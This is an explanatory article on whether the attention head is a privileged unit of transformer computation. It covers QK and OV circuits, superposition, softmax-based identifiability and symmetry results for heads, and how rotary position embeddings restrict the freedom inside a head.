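# Is the attention head a privileged unit of transformer computation?

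## What an attention head computes and what "privileged" means

An attention head is one of the parallel parts of an attention layer. Attention layers are the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and updates those vectors layer by layer to predict the next token.

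Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. They first have to divide the network into parts, and the obvious way to divide attention is into heads, as the architecture does. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that most earlier work on attention took individual heads as its main units of analysis. They add that an attention layer can also spread one computation across several heads, which complicates that practice. Whether the head is the right part to study, or only a convenient one, depends on what attention computes and what makes a part "privileged".

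### One attention layer, step by step

Every position in the text has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer "reads" the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

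The residual vectors of a text with n positions form the rows of an n × d_model matrix X, where d_model is the width of the residual stream. Each head h has four learned matrices. The query, key and value matrices W_Q^h, W_K^h and W_V^h each map a vector of length d_model to a much shorter one of length d_head, the head dimension. The output matrix W_O^h maps a vector of length d_head back to one of length d_model.

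The head begins by computing a query, a key and a value for each position:

Q^h = X W_Q^h,  K^h = X W_K^h,  V^h = X W_V^h

It then scores every pair of positions. The score of position i on position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of d_head so that scores do not grow with the head dimension. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask discards the score whenever j comes after i.

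A softmax turns each position's scores into weights. It exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last score rises from 0 to 2, the weights become about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first weight falls by over a third, although its score did not change. Within each head, raising one position's score therefore lowers the weights of the others, and the softmax that causes this is the nonlinear step in attention. The table of weights is the attention pattern, A^h.

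The rest is linear. The head averages the value vectors using the weights in A^h, multiplies the result by W_O^h, and adds it to the residual stream. All the heads in a layer do this in parallel on the same X.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that these steps collapse into a shorter form. Multiply the query and key matrices together, and the value and output matrices together:

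W_QK^h = W_Q^h (W_K^h)^T,  W_OV^h = W_V^h W_O^h

With the constant scaling factor absorbed into W_Q^h, and the mask understood, the whole head is then

A^h X W_OV^h, where A^h = softmax(X W_QK^h X^T)

and the attention layer replaces X by X plus the sum of these terms over all its heads. (The 2021 paper writes vectors as columns, so its matrices come in the opposite order. Both versions leave out biases and the normalisation that rescales each vector before a layer reads it.)

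Textbooks usually describe the last step instead as concatenating the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. This is exactly equivalent, because splitting the matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum of each head's contribution. Concatenation runs faster on hardware, but the sum makes it easier to see what each head adds.

### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

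The short form describes a head with two matrices. W_QK^h, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and W_OV^h, the OV circuit, determines what it writes once it attends there. Queries, keys and values are intermediate steps that do not appear in the short form, and only the two matrix products affect the rest of the network.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the two circuits separately. A model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers, and we ignore normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because the softmaxes were the only nonlinear steps and their outputs are now fixed.

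The split also limits what one head can do, because a head has one rule for where to look and another for what to move, and it cannot freely tailor the second to the first. Suppose a head in one of their one-layer models helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit receives only the source word, "keep", so it cannot tell whether the attending word was "in" or "at". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors in the weights of their small models.

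Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of its query and key coordinates by an amount that depends on that position. The QK circuit then becomes a family of matrices, W_Q^h R (W_K^h)^T, with a different rotation R for each distance between the query and key positions. RoPE does not change the OV circuit.

### Rank and head dimension

W_QK^h and W_OV^h are d_model by d_model matrices. Each is the product of two matrices whose shared dimension is only d_head, so its rank (the number of independent directions it can act on) is at most d_head.

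For example, the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained for their study has four layers, a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and 6 heads of dimension 128 in each layer. A head's QK circuit is a 768-by-768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but the head specifies it with two 768-by-128 matrices that have 196,608 entries in total. The OV circuit also has rank at most 128, so the head cannot move information from at least 640 of the 768 dimensions at the source position, and it writes to a subspace of at most 128 dimensions at the destination.

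Elhage and colleagues report that head dimensions of 64 and 128 are common, and that the head dimension is typically between a tenth and a hundredth of the residual stream's width. Most of their models had 12 heads of dimension 64, and one had 32 heads of dimension 128. In all of them, the number of heads times the head dimension equals the width of the residual stream. Under that convention, adding heads to a model of fixed width makes each head smaller. For example, a 768-dimensional model can have 6 heads of dimension 128 or 12 of dimension 64.

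*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that many small heads reduce interference when the residual stream is narrow relative to what it has to represent, but that heads fail for lack of rank when their dimension gets too small. Designers choose the number of heads before training, without knowing how many separate things the layer will learn to do. That is reason enough not to assume that the number of heads matches the number of things the layer does.

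### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image, or the fact that a noun is plural. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "any property that humans understand", excludes properties a network might discover before people do. The paper tentatively settles on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It also adopts the common hypothesis that networks represent features as directions, with a feature active to the extent that the activation vector points in that feature's direction.

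A unit that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. The term was first used for neurons, and by extension a polysemantic head carries out several unrelated behaviours. One proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, so the network can use these for the extra features if it tolerates some interference between them.

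The smallest example in *Toy Models of Superposition* has five features and two dimensions. When the features are often active, the trained model represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the model represents four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A later nonlinear step can filter out a signal that small, and because the features are rarely active, two neighbours seldom fire together and add to the noise.

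### What makes a basis privileged

If features are directions, they may or may not line up with the coordinate axes, which correspond to the individual numbers in the activation vector. A basis is privileged when something about the architecture or the training makes its axes special, so that features tend to line up with them. The axes are arbitrary if the network only writes and reads the vector through matrices. In that case, we can apply any invertible matrix M to the vector and build the inverse of M into every matrix that reads it. The network computes the same thing as before, but every coordinate now means something different.

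A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a layer produces the vector (−7, 1), and the next layer reads it by taking a dot product with (3, 1). The result is −21 + 1 = −20. If we rotate both vectors by about 53 degrees, using the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the activation becomes (−5, −5), the reading vector becomes (1, 3), and the dot product is still −5 − 15 = −20. Rotating two vectors together never changes their dot product, so the same holds for every other input, and no measurement of the network's behaviour could reveal which set of axes it used.

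A ReLU is an activation function that works on each coordinate separately, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. If we put one between the two layers, (−7, 1) in the original coordinates becomes (0, 1), and the reading vector returns 1. In the rotated coordinates, (−5, −5) becomes (0, 0), and the reading vector returns 0. Adjusting the next layer cannot repair this, because no matrix turns (0, 0) into anything else. The ReLU therefore fixes the axes. We can still reorder the coordinates, or double one and halve the weights that read it, without changing the function the network computes, but we cannot mix them.

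MLP layers apply a function of this type to each of their coordinates, which is why those coordinates are called "neurons". Accordingly, Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework paper classifies tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as having a privileged basis, and the residual stream and the queries, keys and values inside a head as lacking one.

### Structural and functional privilege

The word "privileged" has had two meanings so far, and people who disagree about heads often confuse them. A unit is structurally privileged if the architecture singles it out, so that mixing it with other units would change what the network computes, even with a compensating change elsewhere. A unit is functionally privileged if training tends to put one computation in one such unit. The arithmetic above concerns only structure, since it would give the same result for a network with random weights.

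A unit can be structurally privileged without being functionally privileged. Neurons are structurally privileged because the activation function fixes their axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) explains that a privileged basis gives features an incentive to align with neurons, but that features often fail to align. It reports that neurons corresponding to one clean feature seem to be rare in large language models.

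The residual stream is roughly the opposite case, because some of its coordinates stand out even though the argument from M and its inverse implies that none should. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached extreme values. The researchers also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and should be close to 3 if features point in random directions. It was far above 3, and fell almost exactly to 3 when they rotated the activations.

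They then checked whether the model needed those coordinates. They trained a version with a normalisation step that treats all directions alike, and rotated the weight matrices that read from or write to its residual stream. The loss barely changed. The axes therefore had no structural privilege, although training had still made them distinctive. They suspect the cause is the Adam optimiser, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the stored coordinates differently from other directions. They do not claim to have proved this.

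A coordinate can take extreme values without carrying out any one computation. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, come closer to testing function. They matched each residual-stream coordinate in one model with its best-correlated coordinate in another, using 627 sentences, and tested the matches on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models. Coordinates also tracked linguistic properties, such as grammaticality, better than randomly rotated axes did. The best rotation they found did far better than either. The gap between original and rotated axes was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training, which suggests that it comes mainly from learning.

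This is weaker than functional privilege as the term is used here because, as De Varda and colleagues note, an axis can carry more of some information than a random direction would and still respond to several things. Still, it shows that the two kinds of privilege need separate evidence. We can tell from the equations whether a unit has structural privilege, but we have to study trained networks to learn whether it has functional privilege.

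An attention head is a block of coordinates with its own softmax, rather than a single axis. The structural question is whether one could blend two heads and adjust the matrices around them without changing the layer's output for any input. This is probably impossible because each head has a separate softmax. The functional question is whether each head in a trained model tends to do one job that no other head shares. Neither answer implies the other. Even if a head can't be blended with another, it could still do several unrelated jobs or only part of one.

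There are three positions on these questions. The first is that the head is the unit, because the architecture separates heads from one another and researchers have found heads with recognisable functions. The second is that the real units are smaller parts inside a head, such as single directions or low-dimensional subspaces. One candidate is the singular vectors of a head's matrices, the subject of *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026). The third is that the real unit is the whole layer or something that crosses heads, such as the "attentional features" that Jermyn, Olah and Conerly describe in *Further investigation of attention superposition*. Each attentional feature combines one rule for where to attend with one rule for what to move, and a layer might have to fit more of these features than it has heads.

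## The case for the head: each head has its own softmax

The structural case for the head depends on the softmax that each head applies to its own scores. Regrouping an attention layer into different heads changes what the layer computes, whereas without the softmax the layer would be a sum that we could regroup freely, as long as the new heads were large enough. The softmax also makes each head's attention weights sum to one, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others in that head but doesn't affect the weights in other heads.

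### Heads without a softmax

Suppose each head uses its raw scores as its attention pattern. Researchers call designs of this type linear attention. If x_i is the row of X at position i, the layer adds this vector to position i:

Σ_j Σ_h (x_i W_QK^h x_j^T) (x_j W_OV^h)

The sums run over source positions j and heads h. The token vectors x_i and x_j are the same for every head, so we can combine the heads' weights before looking at any text:

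T = Σ_h W_QK^h ⊗ W_OV^h

The symbol ⊗ denotes the tensor product, here the table of products of each entry of W_QK^h with each entry of W_OV^h. T determines the layer's output on every text, so two layers with the same T compute the same function even if they have no head in common.

It is easy to build different heads with the same T. Take two heads and mix their QK circuits at 45 degrees:

new W_QK^1 = (W_QK^1 + W_QK^2)/√2,  new W_QK^2 = (W_QK^2 − W_QK^1)/√2

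We then mix the OV circuits in the same way. When we multiply everything out, cross terms such as W_QK^1 ⊗ W_OV^2 cancel, and T stays the same. With more heads, we can mix the QK circuits with any invertible matrix M if we mix the OV circuits with its inverse transpose. The same argument showed that the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, but here it applies to whole heads instead of single coordinates.

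The simplest example of this freedom is doubling a head's QK circuit and halving its OV circuit. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (2024) shows that in deep networks of attention layers without a softmax, for typical weights, rescaling is the only freedom left once we multiply together the matrices that always act as a product. A softmax removes this freedom too. Doubling the scores from (2, 0) to (4, 0) raises the first token's attention weight from 0.88 to 0.98, and no constant factor in the OV circuit can undo that change for all inputs.

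The head dimension restricts mixing in a linear layer, because it caps the rank of a head's circuits and the sum of two rank-128 matrices usually has rank 256. Two heads of dimension 128 can mix freely only if the mixed circuits still have rank at most 128, for example because each head uses no more than 64 of its dimensions or because their circuits overlap enough. So heads are somewhat separate even without a softmax, but this separation comes from their size and disappears if we make them wider.

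### Why the softmax stops the mixing

This example restores the softmax and uses a text with two tokens. Head 1 gives them scores of (2, 0) and head 2 gives them (0, 2), so their attention patterns are (0.88, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.88). Scores depend linearly on the QK circuit, so mixing the circuits at 45 degrees mixes the scores in the same way. The new scores are (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41), and the new patterns are (0.50, 0.50) and (0.06, 0.94).

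In the linear layer, we could recover head 1's scores by subtracting the second mixed head's scores from the first's and dividing by √2. The same calculation on the new patterns gives (0.31, −0.31), which is far from head 1's pattern of (0.88, 0.12). For this input, we can get (0.88, 0.12) by taking 1.86 times the first new pattern minus 0.86 times the second. But the weights have to go into the OV circuits, which are fixed matrices, so the same weights must work for every input.

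They fail on an input where head 1's scores are (4, 0) and head 2's are (0, 0). The table gives the attention weight on the first token, calculated from unrounded values.

| | Scores (2, 0) and (0, 2) | Scores (4, 0) and (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Head 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| First mixed head | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Second mixed head | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.86 × first mixed − 0.86 × second mixed | 0.88 | 1.71 |

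The combination gives 1.71 where head 1 has 0.98. To get 0.98 we would need weights of about 1.04 and −0.04, and those fail on the original input.

This rules out recovering head 1's pattern with fixed weights, but perhaps some entirely new pair of OV circuits could still make the mixed heads reproduce the layer's output. A proof by Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, shows why none can. They consider a text with one odd token followed by m copies of another token, and look at the output at the last copy. If a head scores the odd token higher than a copy by s, the head's attention weight on the odd token is

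r/(m + r), where r = e^s

For head 1 in the example, s is 2 and r is 7.39. Its weight on the odd token is 0.88 with one copy, 0.42 with ten and 0.07 with a hundred. For head 2, s is −2 and r is 0.14, so its weight falls from 0.12 to 0.01 when the number of copies rises from one to ten.

The layer's output, minus the output for a text consisting of a single copy, is therefore a sum of terms c_h r_h/(m + r_h), one for each head. The OV circuit affects only c_h. As a function of m, each term goes to infinity at m = −r_h. No text has a negative number of copies, but a formula of this type with H heads is completely determined by its values at m = 1, 2, …, 2H, which correspond to real texts. So if two layers agree on those texts, their formulas must go to infinity at the same values of m.

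The original heads' terms go to infinity at −7.39 and −0.14, and the mixed heads' terms at −1 and −0.06. Changing the OV circuits can make a term larger or smaller, or remove it, but cannot move the point where it goes to infinity. So no choice of OV circuits can make the mixed heads reproduce the original heads' output.

Kim and Kim turn this proof into a procedure for finding a layer's heads from its inputs and outputs. The procedure feeds chosen vectors into the layer and uses only one number per text, the output at the final token. When that output is exact, the procedure recovers every distinct head, though not their order, with probability one. For H heads acting on vectors of length d, it needs 4Hd² − 2H + 1 texts, which is 125 for two heads and vectors of length four. It doesn't need to be given the boundaries between heads, because the layer's function already determines them.

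The exponential is probably not essential to this. Any positive function of the scores, divided by its total over the tokens, gives a weight of the form r/(m + r). *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) studies stacks of single-head layers that use such functions in place of the exponential. For typical weights, the stack's behaviour still determines every layer's scores, except for their sign when the function gives a score and its negative the same value.

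Separate softmaxes can also let a layer do things that a linear one cannot. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies the best way to remove noise from data drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. In its main setting, two softmax heads can implement the best method exactly. One head can do so only if two parameters of the problem match in size, and no network of linear attention layers can even approximate the lowest possible error.

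### The general result and its exceptions

The worked example concerns one way of mixing two heads. In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that softmax heads with different QK circuits can never cancel each other out. If a layer of such heads outputs zero for every text of every length, then every OV circuit in the layer must be zero.

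From this we can work out every way to change a layer's weights without changing its function. If two layers compute the same function, we can subtract one from the other by combining all their heads into one large layer and reversing the signs of the second layer's OV circuits. This large layer always outputs zero. By the theorem, any head whose QK circuit matched no other would have an OV circuit of zero. So each head with a nonzero OV circuit must have a partner in the other layer with the same QK circuit, and their OV circuits must also be equal for the two to cancel. The two layers therefore have the same heads, possibly in a different order.

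Two freedoms remain. We can reorder the heads, and we can change coordinates inside each head in ways that leave its QK and OV circuits the same. Mathematicians call the set of all such changes the layer's symmetry group, and write it here as

S_H × (GL(d_head) × GL(d_head))^H

S_H permutes the H heads. GL(d_head) is the group of invertible d_head × d_head matrices, and each head has two copies of it, one acting on its query and key coordinates and the other on its value and output coordinates. No element of the full group mixes two heads. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* also proves that typical weights allow no further symmetries.

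*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) considers two heads of width four, which have eight internal coordinates between them. If each coordinate carries its query, key and value weights along, the eight can be reordered in 40,320 ways. Only 1,152 of these keep the contents of each head together. The rest mix the heads and generally change the function. In a test, exchanging a single coordinate between the heads changed the output. By contrast, all 40,320 reorderings of eight neurons in an MLP layer leave the function the same.

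Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, tested the same result on trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations within the group preserved the models' outputs to within numerical precision, while transformations outside it caused large errors. They also calculate that a 110-million-parameter transformer has over 1.1 million redundant dimensions. This agrees with the total for twelve layers of twelve 64-dimensional heads, where each head has 2 × 64² redundant dimensions and all 144 heads together have 1,179,648.

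The number of heads therefore affects how many ways a layer's function can vary, even when the number of weights is fixed. An attention layer of width 768 has 2,359,296 weights whether it has 6 heads of dimension 128 or 12 of dimension 64. Redundancy inside the heads takes up 196,608 dimensions with 6 heads but only 98,304 with 12, so the layer with 12 heads has more ways to vary its function. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* reports an experiment that varied the number of heads while holding the number of parameters constant. The amount of data the model could memorise per parameter changed with the number of heads, but most of that variation disappeared when memorisation was measured per non-redundant dimension.

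The result also matters when the task itself has a symmetry. In modular addition, for example, adding one to both inputs always shifts the answer by two. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention*, prove that if an attention layer respects such a symmetry, the symmetry must map whole heads to whole heads, counting heads that share a QK circuit as one. A continuous symmetry, such as rotation by any angle, cannot swap heads gradually, so each head must respect it separately. When they trained a layer on addition modulo 24 and encouraged it to respect the symmetry, the QK circuits of twelve heads formed a single ring, with the symmetry mapping one head's circuit to another's.

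The theorem has exceptions, and they matter for how much weight the argument can bear:

- **Equal QK circuits.** If two heads have the same QK circuit, only the sum of their OV circuits matters. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that we can therefore split one head into two by giving them shares α and 1 − α of its OV circuit.
- **Missing rank.** If a head's circuits have rank below the head dimension, the head has additional freedom inside it. If its OV circuit is zero, its QK circuit can be anything.
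- **Very short texts.** Kim and Kim show that texts of three tokens are enough to tell different sets of heads apart, but two are not. The patterns (0.88, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.88) add up to (1, 1), so if heads 1 and 2 had the same OV circuit, they would do the same on two tokens as a single head that attends equally to both and writes twice as strongly.
- **Layers that erase differences.** Konda shows that if one layer makes all the token vectors identical, the scores in later layers have no effect, and no test of the network's behaviour can recover them.

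Random starting weights are vanishingly unlikely to produce exactly equal circuits, but training could bring two circuits close together. Kim and Kim show that when two circuits are close, knowing that they differ doesn't guarantee accurate recovery, because a small error in the measured outputs can become a very large error in the recovered heads.

Current language models also differ from the textbook layer. Tran, Bui and colleagues extend the theorem to RoPE in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026). RoPE rotates the queries and keys, so any change of coordinates inside a head has to be compatible with the rotations. This removes much of the freedom inside a head, but it does not allow any mixing between heads. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values, so changes of scale have to apply to the whole group (*Same Function, Different Gradients*, 2026).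 Each head still has its own queries and softmax.

The symmetries of a whole network are less clear. Wang and Wang state that a complete model has only the symmetries of its separate layers. Tran, Bui and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no existing work fully characterises the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. They also mention one symmetry that crosses layers, a rotation of the residual stream, which holds exactly for one common type of normalisation. This rotation changes the matrices of every head but leaves every attention pattern unchanged, so it does not blend heads either.

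### Competition between keys

The other half of the argument is that each head has its own softmax, so its keys compete for attention only with one another.

Suppose two tokens, A and B, each have a score of 3, and a resting token has a score of 0. The resting token takes up the attention when nothing relevant is present, and its value is close to zero, so attending to it has little effect. If one head handles both A and B, each gets a weight of e³/(2e³ + 1), or 0.49. If A and B have separate heads, and each head scores the other head's token so low that its weight is negligible, each token gets a weight of e³/(e³ + 1), or 0.95, in its own head.

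The shared head cannot make up the difference with higher scores, because two equal weights can never exceed 0.5 each. Doubling its OV circuit does not work either. A and B would then each contribute 0.98 when both are present, which is about right, but either token alone would contribute 1.9. The separate heads give 0.95 per token in both cases.

If A and B never occur in the same text, the shared head gives whichever one appears 0.95 of its attention, as a separate head would. Splitting the head increases the total attention on the resting token, but this has no effect if that token's value is zero. So competition is a reason to treat a head as one unit only when the keys it responds to occur together.

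Competition is also useful because it lets a head follow a priority rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". The head only has to score A higher than B. Suppose the scores are 6 for A, 3 for B and 0 for the resting token. When A is absent, B gets a weight of 0.95. When A is present, A gets 0.95 and B falls to 0.05, even though B's score is unchanged.

Two heads that each score only their own token cannot implement this rule, because B would get 0.95 in its head whether or not A was present. To make B's weight depend on A, B's head would have to score A too, which puts both tokens back under the same softmax. Rules like this are a good reason to study the whole head, because splitting it into one part for A and another for B, each with its own softmax, would lose the rule.

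We don't know how often trained models do this. In *HeadVis*, a study published in May by the AI company Anthropic, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe how a head could follow such a rule and ask whether it is a fundamental part of attention. They had only studied attention from one query token to one key token at a time, which cannot detect logic that depends on several keys competing. If priority rules turn out to be common, dividing heads into smaller parts will often destroy something the model uses, but if they are rare, the shared softmax may matter much less in practice than it does in the equations.

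### From structure to function

The head is structurally privileged. If a head's OV circuit is not zero and no other head has the same QK circuit, the function that the layer computes determines that head's circuits. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) compares a head in this respect to a neuron whose output is a sequence of vectors. But we can apply any invertible transformation to the space of a head's outputs, whereas we can only rescale a neuron.

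Whether the head is a functionally privileged unit remains an open question. The competition example even shows how a head could contain several unrelated rules with little interference between them, if their tokens never occur together.

The theorems guarantee only that mixing two heads changes the output for some input. The change may be small, and the input may never occur in real text. When all the scores in a head are close to zero, the softmax is nearly linear, and some mixtures barely change the output. For example, if two heads have scores (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), we can replace each head's scores with twice its own minus the other's, then try to recover head 1's original pattern as two-thirds of the first new pattern plus one-third of the second. This gives the first token an attention weight of 0.549, when the correct value is 0.550. With original scores of (2, 0) and (0, 2), the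 same procedure gives 0.67 instead of 0.88. So the boundary between two heads is much weaker when they spread their attention almost evenly than when they focus sharply.

Later layers do not have direct access to the boundary between heads, because they receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) points out that infinitely many sets of head outputs give the same sum, so the sum alone is not enough to determine what each head contributed. This is consistent with Kim and Kim's recovery procedure, which compares the layer's outputs on many chosen texts, whereas a later layer has only the vectors from the text at hand. Training could still keep the contributions apart, though the architecture does not require it. Elhage and colleagues note in their 2021 framework that heads can easily write to completely separate subspaces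 of the residual stream, because each head uses so few dimensions.

There is some evidence that separate training runs produce similar heads. Tran, Bui and colleagues took a trained model and retrained only its first attention layer several times, each from a different random start. They then paired up the heads from two runs, aligned the coordinates within each pair, and measured the loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss usually rises in the middle of such a line. In six-layer models with four heads per layer, the alignment reduced this rise to between 7% and 12% of its size without any alignment.

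That suggests the two runs had found similar heads, but the rest of the network was identical and frozen, so each run had less room to find a different solution. When the researchers retrained whole models on large datasets, including the language dataset WikiText-103, they found no such low-loss line. They caution that the line may not exist, or that their alignment may not have been good enough to find it.

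Someone could accept the structural argument and still doubt that the heads in a given model are the right parts to study. Luger and colleagues expect a true unit of attention to look roughly like a head, perhaps with a different head dimension or a modified nonlinear step. On that view, the head is the right type of object, but a given model may have too few heads or heads of the wrong size.

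## The case for smaller units: directions and subspaces inside a head

A model's attention heads may be too large, and the right parts to study may lie inside them. Directions and subspaces are more promising candidates than the individual numbers in a head's queries, keys and values, because those numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

### Why single coordinates have no fixed meaning

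Since only the product of a head's query and key matrices affects its scores, we can multiply the query matrix by any invertible d_head × d_head matrix M, as long as we multiply the key matrix by the inverse transpose of M:

new W_Q = W_Q M,  new W_K = W_K (M⁻¹)^T

The new scores are X W_Q M M⁻¹ W_K^T X^T, which equal the old scores because M M⁻¹ is the identity. Similarly, replacing W_V by W_V N and W_O by N⁻¹ W_O, for any invertible N, leaves the OV circuit unchanged. The freedom to choose M and N is the head's rotational freedom, although these matrices can also stretch or shear.

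Suppose a head of dimension two has a query (1, 2) and a key (3, 1). The score is 3 + 2 = 5. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the score is still 2 + 3 = 5. The first coordinate contributed 3 before the rotation and 2 after it. If we instead rotate both vectors until the query lies along the first axis, that coordinate contributes all 5. So how much each coordinate contributes to the score depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

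Stretching also changes which keys look alike. The keys (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If we divide the first coordinate of every key by 10 and multiply the first coordinate of every query by 10, the scores stay the same, but the keys become (0.3, 1) and (0.1, 3), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.97.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, apply this point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys with high cosine similarity to other keys. Two copies of a model could compute the same function and still discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, but they argue that cosines between keys can't explain what the head computes. They suggest measuring how much the attention scores would change, on average over real queries, if one key replaced the other,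 a quantity that is the same in all coordinates.

Training might still favour particular coordinates, as it does in the residual stream. Morrow (2026) looked for signs of this in a small model trained on Shakespeare, in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*. Plain gradient descent hardly moved the weights along the redundant directions, since the loss doesn't change along them. AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimiser, moved the weights a lot along these directions.

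Morrow then ran AdamW again and, every 200 steps, replaced each head's query and key matrices with a balanced pair that had the same product. This barely changed the loss, so AdamW's drift seems not to have helped. But Morrow chose each new pair to be as close as possible to the old one, so the replacements mostly undid stretches, and the experiment is weaker evidence about rotations.

### What stays the same in all coordinates

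*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) describes a head by its QK circuit, which does not depend on the choice of basis because M cancels.

Each head also reads from one well-defined subspace each for its queries, keys and values, and writes to one. For example, the columns of W_Q span the part of the residual stream that affects the head's queries. Multiplying by M mixes these columns but doesn't change their span. As Yao and colleagues point out, M has no effect on the residual stream, so we can compare these subspaces between heads.

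In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, each head's queries depend on a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. This subspace belongs to the head as a whole, so to find smaller units we need something that picks out particular directions within it. In many current models, the position encoding picks out some directions within a head.

### How RoPE narrows the freedom

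RoPE rotates each pair of query and key coordinates at its own speed as position increases. Suppose one pair turns by 1 radian per token and another by 0.01 radians. If a query and a key ten tokens apart match with strength 1 in the fast pair, the match adds cos(10), or −0.84, to the score. The same match in the slow pair adds cos(0.1), or 0.995. Moving information from one pair to the other therefore changes how the score depends on distance.

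Yao and colleagues prove exactly which changes survive. Because RoPE puts a rotation R between the query and key matrices, M has to satisfy

M R M⁻¹ = R

for every distance. In other words, M must commute with all the rotations. If every pair turns at a different speed, we can do only two things to a pair: rotate it by some angle, and stretch it in the queries while shrinking it equally in the keys. That makes two free parameters per pair. A head of dimension 128 has 64 pairs, so it has 128 free parameters on the query-key side, compared with 128² = 16,384 without RoPE. If several pairs turn at the same speed, more changes survive.

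Morrow reaches the same count by a less formal argument. *GaugeQuant* (2026) gives half as many, because it counts rotations but not stretches. RoPE doesn't act on values, so the value-output side keeps all 16,384.

RoPE divides the query-key side of a head into two-dimensional planes. These planes are structurally privileged because mixing two of them changes the scores, and each plane adds the same amount to a score in all permitted coordinates. The two coordinates within a plane remain arbitrary. Yao and colleagues show that even the lengths of keys are arbitrary, because we can stretch each plane by a different amount.

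Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom further, since heads that share keys must also share M. Morrow's example is Meta's Llama 2 70B, in which 64 heads share 8 sets of keys. Sharing alone reduces the free parameters on the query-key side of a layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072. With RoPE as well, Morrow's formula gives 1,024.

Some models also normalise each query and key to a standard length before taking the dot product. Stretching some coordinates more than others would then change the scores, because it would affect the lengths of different queries by different amounts. Rotations can still leave the scores unchanged, but many of these models multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor after normalising. If the factors differ, a rotation mixes coordinates that the model scales differently, and few changes other than reordering coordinates or flipping their signs preserve the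 scores. Even single query and key coordinates are therefore structurally privileged in such a model.

Evidence suggests that models learn to use the structure RoPE creates. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, found that very large entries concentrate in specific regions of the query and key vectors in various language models, but not in the value vectors. They trace this to RoPE and report that it appears from the first layers on. We would expect this pattern if coordinates become special only where the architecture restricts the freedom to change them.

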